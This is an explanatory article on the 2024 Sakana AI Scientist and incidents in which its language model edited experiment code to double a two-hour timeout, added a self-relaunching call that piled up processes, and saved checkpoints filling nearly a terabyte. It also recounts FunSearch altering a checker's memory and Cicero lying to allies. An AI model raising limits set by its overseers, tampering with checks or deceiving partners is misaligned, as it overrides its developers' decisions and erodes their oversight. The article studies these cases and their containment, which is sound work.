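# The Sakana AI Scientist's edits to its own time limits

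## How the AI Scientist ran its experiments

The AI Scientist is a program that carries out small machine learning research projects and writes them up as papers. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, generate the ideas, code and text. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, released the program in August 2024 with partners at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, presented it as the first system to automate research from idea to finished manuscript, for less than 15 dollars per paper. They also reported that it sometimes tried to extend a time limit on its experiments and once wrote code that relaunched itself endlessly.

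Readers disagree about those edits. Some say the program bypassed limits its developers had imposed, or see an early sign of a program seeking more resources for itself. Others see ordinary coding mistakes made under an unclear instruction. Another question is whether the edits count as specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal statement of a task while missing what its designers intended. Judging these readings requires knowing which file the program changed and what information it had at the time.

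### From template to paper

Every run started from a template, a small set of files that people had written for one area of research. Lu and colleagues prepared three templates. One trains diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in steps, on simple two-dimensional shapes such as the outline of a dinosaur. Another trains a small language model on Shakespeare and other text. The third is for studying grokking, in which some networks begin to answer unseen examples correctly only long after they have fitted their training data.

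Each template contains a plotting program, a skeleton paper, and a Python program, `experiment.py`, that trains a small network and saves its scores. According to the setup instructions in *AI Scientist*, a copy of the public code, the user first runs `experiment.py` unmodified with the command `python experiment.py --out_dir run_0`. The scores from that run are the baseline for later experiments.

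The work then went through three phases: idea generation, experimental iteration and paper write-up. In the first phase, the language model received the code of `experiment.py` and a list of its earlier ideas. It had to propose a new idea, give it a title, outline the code changes and rate the idea from 1 to 10 for interest, feasibility and novelty. The system searched Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and dropped ideas that were too similar to published work. A full run produced about fifty ideas.

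The second phase turned an idea into code and results, and all the disputed edits happened there. In the third, the model filled in the skeleton paper section by section, using the notes and figures from the experiments. A language model, given another set of prompts, then reviewed the paper as a conference referee would. Sakana AI counted this review as a fourth process in its announcement, so some descriptions of the system list four stages instead of the report's three.

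### The experiment loop

The language model worked on the files through Aider, an open-source coding assistant that sends a request and the relevant files to a model and writes the model's changes back into the files. Lu and colleagues report that Aider, with the best models of the time, solved only 18.9% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub. The developers built another layer of code around Aider, called the harness, which sends the prompts, starts the experiments and reports back what happened.

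The report follows in detail one idea for which the loop went well. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 had proposed splitting the network inside a diffusion model into two branches, one for the overall shape of the data and one for local detail, with a learned weight to balance them. The harness gave Aider an idea like this, along with the baseline scores, and prompted it to plan a list of experiments. Aider then edited `experiment.py` to carry out the first experiment, and the harness ran the script with a numbered folder for the output.

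If the run finished, the harness sent the scores to Aider, which wrote notes on them in the style of a laboratory journal, revised the plan and edited the script for the next experiment. In the diffusion example, after weak early results, the model reworked the part of the network that balances the branches. On the dinosaur data, the estimated distance between generated and real points eventually fell from the baseline of 0.989 to 0.862, a 12.8% improvement. After up to five such rounds, Aider went on to the figures.

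If the run failed, the harness returned the error, and Aider had to repair the script and try again. Lu and colleagues write that it could re-attempt up to four times, but their list of settings gives four as the maximum number of attempts per experiment, so it is unclear whether the first run counts. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the same limits for the 2024 system, now called the template-based version. A newer version writes its own starting code, does not use Aider and explores many variants of an experiment in parallel. The reported edits come from the 2024 system.

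The time limit, or timeout, is the maximum running time of one experiment. In the final experiments it was 7,200 seconds, or two hours. If an experiment exceeded the limit, the system returned an error for the model to fix, just as it did after a crash. The developers did this to make the process more robust. They wanted the model to make the experiment faster, for instance by using a smaller network or fewer training steps.

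The arrangement often worked as Lu and colleagues had hoped, and sometimes better. They had forgotten to create the output folder in the grokking template, for example, but in the runs that produced a paper, the model detected the resulting error and corrected the script. It could do this because it was free to change any line of the file. Lu and colleagues note that this freedom occasionally led to unexpected outcomes.

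With these settings, the experiments for a single idea could run for up to about forty hours (five experiments, four attempts at each, two hours per attempt). Actual use was far lower, with about fifty ideas taking about 12 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, or just under two processor-hours per idea including all its experiments. The templates were small by design, and the basic Shakespeare run finishes within a few minutes. An experiment that reached the two-hour limit had probably grown far beyond its original template or contained a fault that made it very slow.

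### Experiment script and harness

The dispute turns on the difference between two files. The experiment script, `experiment.py`, contains the research itself: the data, the network, the training and the scores. The harness file, `perform_experiments.py`, runs that script and deals with the result. On the hosting site Hugging Face, pradachan, in *AI-Scientist*, put up a copy of the released code in which the harness file sits beside the programs for generating ideas, writing papers and reviewing them. The experiment scripts are elsewhere, one in each template's folder. In outline the two files do the following:

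```
experiment.py             (the model edits this file)

    read the name of the output folder
    load the data
    build and train a small network
    save the scores

perform_experiments.py    (the model does not edit this file)

    send the idea and the baseline scores; ask for a plan and an edit
    repeat:
        run experiment.py for at most 7,200 seconds
        if it finishes:
            send back the scores; ask for the next experiment
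        if it crashes or runs out of time:
            send back the error; ask for a repair
    stop at the limit on experiments or on attempts
```

The model's job was to change the experiment script. The harness was not among the files that Aider had to work on, and its code does not appear in the prompts that Lu and colleagues print. The model's information about the harness came from messages containing the command that would start the script, the scores and the errors. This information was limited. In the diffusion paper, for example, the model wrote that the experiments had run on V100 processors, an older Nvidia type, when they had run on H100s. The developers remark that it had no way to determine which type was used.

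The statement that the system "changed its time limit" can describe two different events. In the released code, the time limit is enforced by the harness, the program that supervises the experiment. To change that limit, the model would have had to edit the harness, which is outside the experiment. But a Python script can also set its own limit and stop after a given number of seconds. The model's task was to edit the experiment's script, so it could raise a limit set there without changing the harness. The phrase "its own code" is also ambiguous. It could mean the harness, which is part of the AI Scientist proper, or the experiment that the AI Scientist was working on.

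Although the files were separate, little confined the script once it was running. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, network connections and resources a program can use. Lu and colleagues describe the direct sandboxing in their code as minimal, so the script could do most of what a Python program normally can. Without any change to the harness, it could start other programs, including a second copy of itself, or fill a disk.

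Because the code is public, outsiders can examine this arrangement and run it themselves. *AI Scientist in Practice* (2025), an independent attempt to reproduce the system, kept the original settings wherever possible and set out to test, among other things, whether the AI Scientist ran experiments reliably.

### The language models

The developers ran the system with four language models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o were available only through their makers' online services. DeepSeek Coder, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Meta's Llama-3.1 405b had open weights, which means anyone could download the trained models. The table shows how many of the ideas that passed the novelty check also completed the experiment phase for each template.

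| Model | Diffusion | Language modelling | Grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 38 of 49 | 20 of 50 | 25 of 47 |
| GPT-4o | 17 of 41 | 30 of 44 | 22 of 51 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 32 of 42 | 23 of 37 | 38 of 46 |
| Llama-3.1 405b | 21 of 31 | 21 of 41 | 30 of 36 |

In total, the AI Scientist completed 317 of 515 ideas, or about six in ten. Failure was common even after repeated attempts at repair. Success rates varied a good deal between templates. Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose papers the developers judged the best, completed more than three quarters of its diffusion ideas but only two fifths of its language modelling ideas.

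These models were trained before the work began, and the loop appears to have left them unchanged. Lu and colleagues describe no step that trains them further, and their 2026 account states that the system uses existing foundation models, which are large models that serve many purposes. The experiment script does train the small networks under study, but training them does not affect the language model that wrote the script.

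Within a run, a model could adjust only to the text it was given. Aider included the execution history at every step, so a model on its third attempt at an experiment could take account of what had gone wrong in the first two. The model received no reward for completing an experiment and no penalty for a time-out, in the machine-learning sense of numbers that a training procedure uses to adjust a model's weights. After a time-out, it received only another message and another request to edit the file.

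## What the system did, and what is documented

Nearly everything publicly known about the edits comes from the system's developers. In the limitations section of their 2024 report, under "Safe Code Execution", Lu and colleagues describe four unexpected things that happened when the AI Scientist edited and ran experiment scripts. Sakana AI retold two of them in its announcement, under the heading "The AI Scientist Bloopers", and published screenshots of the code changes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints the screenshots, with a statement from the developers, in a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning.

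These three accounts are not independent. Cong Lu and Jeff Clune helped develop the AI Scientist and co-wrote the 2026 collection, and the developers' statement in it repeats several sentences of the announcement almost word for word. Agreement among the accounts therefore shows only that the developers' story has stayed much the same.

### The four behaviours

The table sets out what the 2024 report contains on each behaviour, and whether a screenshot exists.

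| Behaviour | How often | Reported result | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the code to extend the time limit | "In some cases" | None given | Yes |
| Editing the experiment script to relaunch itself | One run | A growing number of Python processes, which people had to stop | Yes |
| Saving a checkpoint at every update step | One run | Nearly a terabyte of files | No |
| Importing unfamiliar Python libraries | "Occasionally" | None given | No |

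A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights that a training program saves to disk so that it can resume after an interruption or researchers can examine the network later. Programs usually save one every few hundred or few thousand updates to the weights. In this run, the model changed the script to save one after every update.

Lu and colleagues do not give the size of the network or the number of steps, but a rough calculation shows how a small experiment could fill so much space. If the network had 10 million weights of four bytes each, one checkpoint would take 40 megabytes, and 25,000 checkpoints would take a terabyte. Many training programs also save two more numbers per weight so that they can resume training exactly, in which case about 8,300 steps would be enough.

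The report gives no reason for this edit from either the model or the developers, and it may simply have been careless. Closely spaced checkpoints can have a scientific use, such as showing exactly when a network changes in a study of grokking, but nothing in the record connects this run to the grokking template.

The developers give the least detail about the fourth behaviour, importing unknown Python libraries. They name no library and report no harm from one. A Python library is a package of code written by other people, and importing one runs some of that code with the same permissions as the script. An unknown library could therefore do anything the script could, which is presumably why the developers wrote that these imports made their safety concerns worse.

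They also leave open whether the libraries were already on the machine. Python returns an error if a script imports a library that isn't installed, so a new library would need a separate installation step. A Japanese user's walkthrough on note.com describes the released program as installing new libraries one after another during experiments, and advises readers to run it inside a container, a common kind of sandbox. The description of the installations is a passing remark in a personal blog post, so it adds only a little support.

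### The time-limit edit

The first screenshot contains the message "Run 2 timed out after 7200 seconds". This looks like a status line from the harness, and the time matches the two-hour limit that the developers mention in their statement to Dharna and colleagues. Run 0 is the baseline, so run 2 was the second experiment for its idea. The first experiment had presumably finished within the limit.

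The model generated a plan to modify `experiment.py`, with the stated aim "Increase the timeout limit or add a mechanism to handle timeouts". The code change then raised the limit from two hours to four.

The developers wanted the experiment to run faster, but neither of the two options in the plan would do that. The second option, a mechanism to handle time-outs, is vague. It could mean a way around the limit, or it could mean having the script save its partial results and stop cleanly before the two hours were up. Programmers often do the latter with long jobs, and it would have respected the limit. The model chose the first option.

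In the plan, the model also stated plainly what it was about to change and why. The screenshot therefore shows no sign of concealment, although two short pieces of text are too little to settle whether the model concealed anything elsewhere.

The written accounts differ slightly from the screenshot. According to the 2024 report, the system tried to extend the time limit "arbitrarily", but the one edit shown only doubles it. The word may refer to other cases that the developers did not publish. The report also says the behaviour occurred in some cases, while the announcement mentions only one.

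In a caption in *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues write that the AI "doubled down" on changing the limit from two hours to four. This would normally mean that the model had already tried to change the limit and then persisted, but it may equally be a play on the doubling of the number. No other account mentions repeated attempts within one run.

### The self-relaunch edit

The second screenshot shows a change that adds an `os.system` call to the experiment script. This Python function passes a command to the operating system, much as if someone had typed it into a terminal. The command started the script again.

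The model gave a reason for the change: "This will ensure the next experiment is automatically started after the current one completes". This reason concerns the order of the work and does not mention the time limit, a shortage of time or any wish to keep the program running. In a later statement to Dharna and colleagues, however, the developers gave both edits as examples of "sneaky ways to run code for longer", a description that fits the first screenshot much better than the second.

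A language model's explanation is weak evidence about what produced its output, because the model generates the explanation the same way it generates the code. Dharna and colleagues, discussing a different anecdote, say it is still an open question whether researchers can trust the reasoning that models write out. The stated reason does at least fit the task, since the model was working through a list of experiments and wrote code to start the next one.

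The call was unnecessary, because the harness already started every experiment. It also could not have done what the model described. Relaunching `experiment.py` runs whatever code the file contains at that moment, and the harness prompted the model for the next experiment's code only after the current run had finished. Until then, each relaunch would repeat the same experiment.

### How the copies piled up

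The 2024 report describes an "uncontrolled increase in Python processes". A process is one running instance of a program, with its own share of the computer's memory. The processes accumulated because a program that calls `os.system` pauses until the command it started has finished, so each copy of the script stayed open while the next one ran. A script that restarted itself in another way would not necessarily cause such an increase, because the old copy could exit as the new one began.

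When the command starts another copy of the same script, the pause never ends. The first copy waits for the second to finish, but the second reaches the same line, starts a third and waits for that one, and so on.

The following example is a reconstruction. It assumes that the call comes at the end of the script, as the model's stated reason suggests, and that training takes five minutes.

```
# Reconstruction for illustration, not the code in the screenshot

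import os

train_network()      # takes five minutes
save_scores()
os.system("python experiment.py --out_dir=run_2")   # start a copy and wait
```

| Minutes elapsed | Event | Copies alive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The harness starts copy 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Copy 1 finishes training, starts copy 2 and waits | 2 |
| 10 | Copy 2 finishes training, starts copy 3 and waits | 3 |
| 15 | Copy 3 finishes training, starts copy 4 and waits | 4 |
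| 60 | Copy 12 finishes training, starts copy 13 and waits | 13 |

After *n* launches, including the first one by the harness, *n* copies are alive, with one training and the other *n* − 1 waiting. If training takes *t* minutes, the number of copies after *T* minutes is *T*/*t*, rounded down, plus 1. The number of processes could be somewhat higher, since `os.system` may start a small helper program for each command.

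This growth is steady and slower than that of a fork bomb, a program in which every copy starts two or more others without waiting, so the number of copies keeps doubling. The pace depends mainly on where the call sits in the script. If the call came before the training, each new copy would reach it within a few seconds. At five seconds per launch, about 720 copies would exist after an hour, and none would have trained anything.

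Waiting copies use little processing power, but they still hold memory. If each held two gigabytes on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor, about forty copies would fill it. In the five-minute example, that would take a little over three hours.

The time limit would not reliably have ended the chain. The harness would have counted the whole chain as one unfinished experiment, because copy 1 was still waiting, and would have stopped copy 1 after two hours. On Linux, stopping a program does not normally stop the other programs it has started. By then the example has 25 copies, and the remaining 24 could keep launching more for as long as the call stayed in the file. This may be why someone had to step in by hand, though the developers do not explain what they did.

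The two accounts of how the episode ended do not quite match. The 2024 report mentions manual intervention, while the 2026 statement describes the script as "endlessly calling itself and crashing". If only the newest copy had crashed, for example because it ran out of memory, the copy that started it would have stopped waiting and reached the end of its own code. Each earlier copy would then have done the same, and the chain would have ended without intervention. Perhaps the whole machine became unusable, or perhaps "crashing" loosely describes what people saw before they intervened.

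### What is not public

The developers have not said which language model made any of the edits. They tested four, and the two screenshots may come from different ones. This could matter because the models differed in ability. Lu and colleagues note that DeepSeek Coder often failed to call Aider's tools correctly, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced the best papers. A confused edit would be less surprising from a model that often struggled with its tools than from the strongest of the four. Neither run's template, research idea or date is documented.

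The complete exchanges around the edits are missing too. A screenshot leaves out the earlier prompts and the model's next reply. The full exchanges would show whether the model had already tried to speed up the slow experiment, and whether it removed the `os.system` call once something went wrong.

Some of this material probably existed at one time. Lu and colleagues write that the system saved copies of all files when it executed them, and they released papers, run files and logs with the code. An outside reader who compared the screenshots with the released logs found no matching run. The edits may date from an earlier stage of development, or the run may have ended in a time-out or manual shutdown, produced no paper, and so been left out of the release.

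There is also no count of the time-limit edits. In the reported tests, 515 ideas reached the experiment phase. Each idea allowed up to five experiments, with up to four attempts at each, so experiment scripts could have run as many as 10,300 times, although the real number must have been much lower. "In some cases" could mean three of these runs or several dozen. The edits may also have happened outside the reported tests.

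Measuring how often the model responded to a time-out by trying to raise the limit would require the total number of time-outs as well as an exact count of the edits. Five attempts in six time-outs would suggest regular behavior, while five in 500 would suggest an occasional exception in a system that usually made its experiments shorter. The report's figures for ideas that failed during the experiment phase do not separate time-outs from crashes and other failures.

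No source establishes that the longer limit ever took effect. The 2024 report says the system "attempted" to extend the limit, and the announcement says it "tried". The screenshot shows that the model wrote the change, but not that the edited script ran or that any experiment lasted longer than two hours. Whether an experiment could have run that long depends on whether the harness or the script enforced the limit.

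## The developers' view: a bypass of limits that called for a sandbox

Lu and colleagues were troubled by the model's response to time-outs. In some cases, it tried to extend the time limit instead of making the experiment faster. They call this creative, but add that bypassing an experimenter's constraints "has potential implications for AI safety". Their concern applies whether or not any experiment ran for longer than two hours.

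### Why a harmless edit could matter

Lu and colleagues make this point in a single sentence. A fuller argument would start from why people put limits on a program, which is that they cannot foresee everything it will do. The developers decided that one experiment deserved at most two hours of computing time, and they returned time-outs to the model so that it would work within that limit.

The model could have shortened the experiment by changing other parts of the file it was already editing. The grokking template, for example, trains twelve networks per run, using three random seeds on each of four datasets. Using one seed would cut the training to a third but make the results somewhat less reliable. Raising the limit leaves the experiment as slow as before and replaces the developers' decision with the model's.

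Little was at stake in this case, since at worst a processor would have been busy for two more hours. But a limit on running time is the same basic kind of limit as a spending cap or a rule that a person must approve a purchase. If a program edits any limit that stops it from finishing a task, the harm depends on what that limit was protecting.

This argument does not depend on the model's motive, because a limit fails whether the model raises it deliberately or through confusion. Showing that the edit was a mistake would therefore not refute the argument. A more serious objection is that nobody had told the model to leave the limit alone, which would make "bypass" the wrong word.

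Lu and colleagues cite as precedent a 2020 collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and others about evolutionary algorithms, which vary programs at random and keep the ones that do best. Dharna and colleagues retell one of the cases in their sequel to that collection. Researchers studying self-copying programs wanted to prevent any increase in copying speed, so they tested each mutant in a separate environment and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because some programs had evolved to stop copying whenever they received the inputs used in the test.

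Those programs got around the limit without understanding anything, which shows that a limit can fail without anyone or anything intending it. But the precedent does not explain why the AI Scientist's language model wrote this particular edit. Over many generations, the filter favored programs that could get past it, while the model went through no comparable selection during its runs.

Dharna and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, citing the AI Scientist as a sign that exploiting research infrastructure may be more efficient for an optimizer than doing the research honestly. They also group it with Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. Cicero sometimes went silent when an honest reply would have revealed a plan to break an alliance, and afterwards falsely claimed to have missed its ally's messages. The published edits support much less than this, because the AI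 Scientist's model stated its plan to raise the limit and received no reward for getting an experiment to finish.

Another case in the collection comes closer to an attack on infrastructure. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind program, uses a language model to write and improve code for mathematical problems. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch had found where the computer's memory held the correct answer, which a checker compared with the program's output, and had then changed that memory to make the answer easier to reach. Nothing in the published record suggests that the AI Scientist interfered with its harness in this way.

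### Three accounts in two years

The developers have described the edits in their 2024 report, in Sakana AI's announcement of the same month, and in a statement for the 2026 collection. The three accounts contain nearly the same facts but differ in tone.

| | 2024 report | 2024 announcement | 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Safe Code Execution" | "The AI Scientist Bloopers" | "The AI Scientist Breaks Out of Constraints" |
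| Purpose of the edits | None given | To "increase its chance of success" | To run code for longer and increase its chance of success |
| Judgment | Creative, with possible implications for safety | Interesting and unexpected | "Sneaky", but easy to spot and patch |
| Containment | "Minimal direct sandboxing" | Sandboxing can mitigate the issues | "A controlled sandbox" |

The announcement attributed a purpose to the edits that the report does not mention. That purpose is plausible for the time-limit edit, since an experiment with four hours is more likely to finish than one with two. It makes little sense for the self-relaunch, which could only repeat an experiment that had already run. The developers offer no evidence of this purpose beyond the edits.

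Sakana AI also said in its announcement that the full report discussed safe code execution and sandboxing "in depth". That discussion is two paragraphs long, and the second is mostly about the benefits of having few guardrails.

The word "sneaky" suggests an attempt to avoid notice, which does not fit a model that wrote down what it was about to change. The developers may have meant it as a joke, since the same statement compares the system to an early-stage researcher taking first steps, and a heading like "Bloopers" suggests little alarm. Their serious worry in 2026 is what a later, "more Machiavellian and devious agent" might try, and how people could oversee it.

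The developers are probably right that the edits they describe were easy to spot. The model's output mentioned the first edit, the self-relaunch created many processes, and the checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte. But Lu and colleagues write that the relaunch "eventually" required someone to step in, so it had evidently been going on for some time.

Faulty edits are harder to find when they don't cause an error. The developers also warn in the 2024 report that the AI Scientist may implement an idea incorrectly and that this can be difficult to catch. In the language modelling template, where a network has to predict the next character of a text, a few ideas improved the scores by leaking information about later characters into the prediction. This made the results worthless, but no error appeared, so someone had to read the code to discover the problem.

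The same difficulty arose with version 2, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025). Human reviewers scored one of its papers high enough for acceptance at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. When the developers examined the code, they found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, which could make the results unreliable. This was an ordinary research error, but it shows that even a large mistake in a script can go unnoticed.

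### Was there a sandbox?

The accounts of containment conflict. In 2024 the developers wrote that the implementation had minimal direct sandboxing "in the code". In 2026 they said they had let the system execute code within a controlled sandbox, and that the edits occurred despite this. Dharna and colleagues also mention a controlled sandbox environment, with fixed time limits, when they introduce the anecdote.

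Both descriptions could be accurate if the sandbox was outside the code. The released program might have had almost no isolation of its own while the developers ran it in a container or on a dedicated machine. The words "direct" and "in the code" are consistent with this.

Dharna and colleagues (2026) may also have used the word "sandbox" loosely. They write that the system targeted the "evaluation sandbox", and the only feature of it they name is the time limit. A separate output folder, a fixed command and a two-hour limit might count as a sandbox in this loose sense, but they would not stop a script from accessing the rest of the computer.

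The statement may instead blend two versions of the system. The developers wrote it about two years after the first release, for an anecdote that cites papers on both the original system and its successor. Their description of the successor does include restrictions on what its code can access.

None of the three accounts explains the difference. The 2024 wording deserves more weight because the developers wrote it soon after the events and had no reason to invent a weakness in their own system. It also fits the events better, since whatever isolation existed did not stop one run from writing nearly a terabyte of files or another from starting processes until a person intervened. Perhaps the simplest way to reconcile the two descriptions is that the system ran in a container without limits on storage or processes, but this is a guess.

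### What the precautions would have prevented

Lu and colleagues recommend strict sandboxing for the AI Scientist, including containers, limits on storage, and restricted internet access with an exception for Semantic Scholar. In the README of the released code, the developers also warn that the program executes code written by a language model, which may use dangerous packages, access the web or start other processes. They ask users to run the program in a container and restrict its web access.

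A container would have helped most with the self-relaunch. Stopping a container ends every process inside it, including any copies of a script that would otherwise keep running after the original ended. Common container software can also cap memory and the number of processes, which would have limited the chain of copies even with no one watching.

A storage limit would have stopped the checkpoint run with an error once the space was full. The harness would then have returned the error to the model, as it did with any other crash. Restricting internet access would have kept scripts from downloading unfamiliar libraries, although they could still have imported any already installed.

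The system needs internet access to check its ideas and find papers to cite on Semantic Scholar, and to reach any language model available only online. The experiment script doesn't need internet access if its data and libraries are already on the machine. A stricter arrangement would therefore put only the script in the container and keep the harness, the internet connection and the timer outside.

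None of the three measures would have prevented the time-limit edit that prompted the 2024 report's remark about AI safety. A container restricts what a script can reach, but the model can still change the time limit inside the script to any number. The edit is harmless only if a separate program measures the time and ends the run, and the script cannot alter that program. The released harness met the first condition. Because the script ran with so little isolation, the second depended largely on whether the script contained code that would alter the timing program.

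Sakana AI's claim that sandboxing can mitigate these issues is correct in that sandboxing can limit the damage. But it does not make a model more likely to respond to a time-out by speeding up its code. The developers would have had to change the instructions, the error message or the model to achieve that.

Engineers often prefer to remove a dangerous option instead of relying on a program to avoid it. Dharna and colleagues give an example from fusion research, where a program learned to hold hot plasma steady in a reactor by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose. This worked, but it caused so much mechanical strain on the reactor that the physicists asked the researchers not to do it again. The researchers removed those coils from the program's controls and retrained it. Keeping the time limit where the script can't edit it would follow the same approach.

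### The benefits of few guardrails

Lu and colleagues saw the lack of guardrails as partly a benefit. Their main example is the missing output folder in the grokking template, which the model fixed in every run that produced a paper. This is weak evidence that the model fixes such errors reliably, because a run that failed to fix the folder would presumably have had no results to write about.

Results and plots that differed greatly from those in the templates also pleased the developers. In the diffusion paper on two network branches, the model plotted how the balance between the branches changed as noise was removed, which required extensive changes to the code it had received. In another diffusion paper, it trained two specialized networks side by side and colored the generated points to show which network handled which part of the data.

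These benefits came from the freedom to rewrite the experiment, and a container would have preserved nearly all of that freedom. A script can create a folder or draw an unusual plot inside a container as long as it can write to its own working directory. The developers attribute both the repairs and the dangers to the same lack of guardrails, but most of the precautions they recommend would have done little to prevent the repairs.

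A conflict arises only if developers restrict the edits themselves. A rule against changing anything related to errors or running time might have prevented both the time-limit edit and the repair of the missing folder. In both cases, the model received an error and changed the script to make it go away. The developers welcomed the folder repair because the folder was missing by accident, and objected to the time-limit edit because they had set the limit on purpose.

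### Limits and isolation in later versions

The developers kept time limits in the later versions and shortened the limit on individual experiments. Lu and colleagues describe the original system and its successor in their 2026 *Nature* paper.

| System | Limit per experiment | Time per paper | Isolation described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system (2024) | 2 hours | No overall limit given | Minimal |
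| Version 2 (April 2025) | 1 hour | Limit of 15 hours | None in the body of the paper |
| Successor in the *Nature* paper (March 2026) | 1 hour | Several hours to over 15 hours | File access within a folder for each run |

Yamada and colleagues describe 15 hours as a maximum they had set, whereas the 2026 paper includes "over 15 hours" in the normal range. The developers may have raised or dropped the overall limit between the two papers, but they do not comment on the difference.

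A more important change is how the system handles failure. In 2024 the model had to repair the same script within a few attempts or lose the experiment. Version 2 explores a tree in which each node is one version of an experiment. If a node fails, the system records the error, marks the node as buggy and can continue from another. It may still return to the faulty script, but a single slow experiment no longer holds up the whole project. This probably makes extending the time limit less useful, although Yamada and colleagues introduce the tree to allow deeper research and do not connect it with the earlier edits.

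Version 2 also contains a rule that encourages the system to use more of its allotted hour. During the main research stage, the system checks how long experiments take and suggests making them more complex if they finish well before the time limit. This could push some experiments closer to the limit.

The 2026 paper gives the fullest description of isolation. In the successor system, a single driver program launches each experiment and watches for errors and time-outs, so the time limit is again enforced outside the generated code. Lu and colleagues add that this code can interact with the operating system only by reading and writing files, in a controlled way, in a separate folder for each run. They do not describe a similar restriction for the original system in the same supplement.

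They do not explain how they enforce the restriction. They mention Python's `subprocess` module, but a program started that way normally has the same permissions as the program that started it. Something else, such as a container or a restricted user account, would have to block access to other files. The description is also hard to reconcile with the successor's use of code that loads datasets from Hugging Face. Unless the data are already on the machine, loading them requires an internet connection, not just access to local files, and a wider exception than the one for Semantic Scholar that the developers recommended in 2024.

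The edits do not appear in the main accounts of the later versions. In their abstract, Yamada and colleagues promise a discussion of AI safety, but their section on limitations and ethics covers the quality of the papers, peer review and disclosure. The body of the paper mentions neither the 2024 edits nor sandboxing. In the README for version 2, however, the developers tell users to run the code in a sandbox such as a Docker container.

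The main text and methods of the *Nature* paper do not mention the edits either, though the authors call for more research to keep exploratory AI safe and aligned with human values. In a post about the publication, Sakana AI lists weak ideas, a lack of rigor, coding difficulties and false citations among the system's limitations, but leaves out the "bloopers" from its first announcement. Five months later, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune devoted a section to the episode in their collection with Dharna.

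## The view that it was an early sign of resource seeking

Two days after Sakana AI's announcement, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, offered a more worrying explanation than the developers had. *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* (Zvi, 2024) treated the edits as a small, real example of instrumental convergence. This is the thesis that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

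### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed an early version of the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a lecture on the paper, he gave the example of a robot whose only goal was to play chess. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. The robot couldn't play chess if it were switched off, so it would try to stop people from switching it off. It would also try to copy itself to other machines and steal resources. These behaviors would follow from its goal and its ability to predict the results of its actions, without anyone having programmed them.

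Omohundro said in the lecture that if people tried to stop a system from improving itself, it would treat any barriers as "problems to solve, something to work around". This comes close to describing the AI Scientist's time-limit edit, but he was talking about a powerful system that had worked out how changing itself would serve its goal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and a more careful statement. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, wrote that some means improve an agent's chances "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. In symbols, a means *M* helps with a goal *G* if

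P(*G* | *M*) > P(*G* | not *M*)

and it is convergent if this holds for many different goals and situations.

The inequality leaves out what the agent understands. An agent will pursue *M* for this reason only if it can recognize that *M* is useful. Bostrom thinks more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize this. He limits the thesis to agents with "a sufficient level of intelligence" and mostly discusses a hypothetical agent that reasons far better than any human.

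Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to file their tax returns, although filing them helps with many other things they want. So the thesis could apply to the AI Scientist even if the program felt no craving for computing time. The program would still need something like a goal and some grasp of what would advance it.

### Mowshowitz's argument

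Going through the developers' list, Mowshowitz described the self-relaunch as the AI creating new instances of itself, the checkpoints as it using "arbitrarily large resources", and the time-limit edit as it deliberately removing limits on its computing. He summed up the three as "more compute, more storage, more copies of itself", all to write the science paper.

Most of the argument is in the last sentence of that quotation. Writing a short machine learning paper has no obvious connection with accumulating computing power, and the developers had not asked the program to accumulate any. Yet the behaviors on their list looked like those that Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted years earlier.

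Mowshowitz did not think the AI Scientist itself was dangerous. He called the episode a harmless toy example and was glad to have it, because it could warn people about more serious problems in later systems.

His post is short and full of jokes, and it leaves the premises unstated. A fuller version of the argument might go like this:

1. More running time, more storage and more copies of itself would help an agent reach almost any goal, so capable agents will tend to seek them.
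2. The AI Scientist took, or tried to take, more of all three.
3. Nobody asked it to.
4. It did so because they would help it finish its paper.
5. The edits are therefore an early case of instrumental convergence.

### Testing the premises

Philosophers dispute even the general prediction. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found that it would lean toward choices that leave less to chance and toward keeping its present desires, but he found no reason to give better than even odds that it would choose to acquire resources. One objection is that his models contain no action much like acquiring resources, which are valuable mainly for what an agent can do with them later. In any case, the AI Scientist had a specific task, and more running time could help with a slow experiment.

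The claim about copies is much weaker. In *AI #77*, his weekly news roundup, Mowshowitz repeated that the system had "instantiated copies of itself". The developers had used similar language, but the edit relaunched only the experiment script, not the language model or the harness. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later essay on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, explains that having copies makes losing any one of them less catastrophic. This advantage depends on the copies having the same goal and being able to carry on the work, but a second copy of a training script has no goal and cannot write the paper.

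The model raised the limit to four hours in response to an error it had to fix, although nobody asked for that specific limit. The edit would be better evidence of resource seeking if the model had made it before an error occurred. The instructions may have played an even larger role in the self-relaunch, since critics of Mowshowitz's reading think a confusing prompt led the model to add the command.

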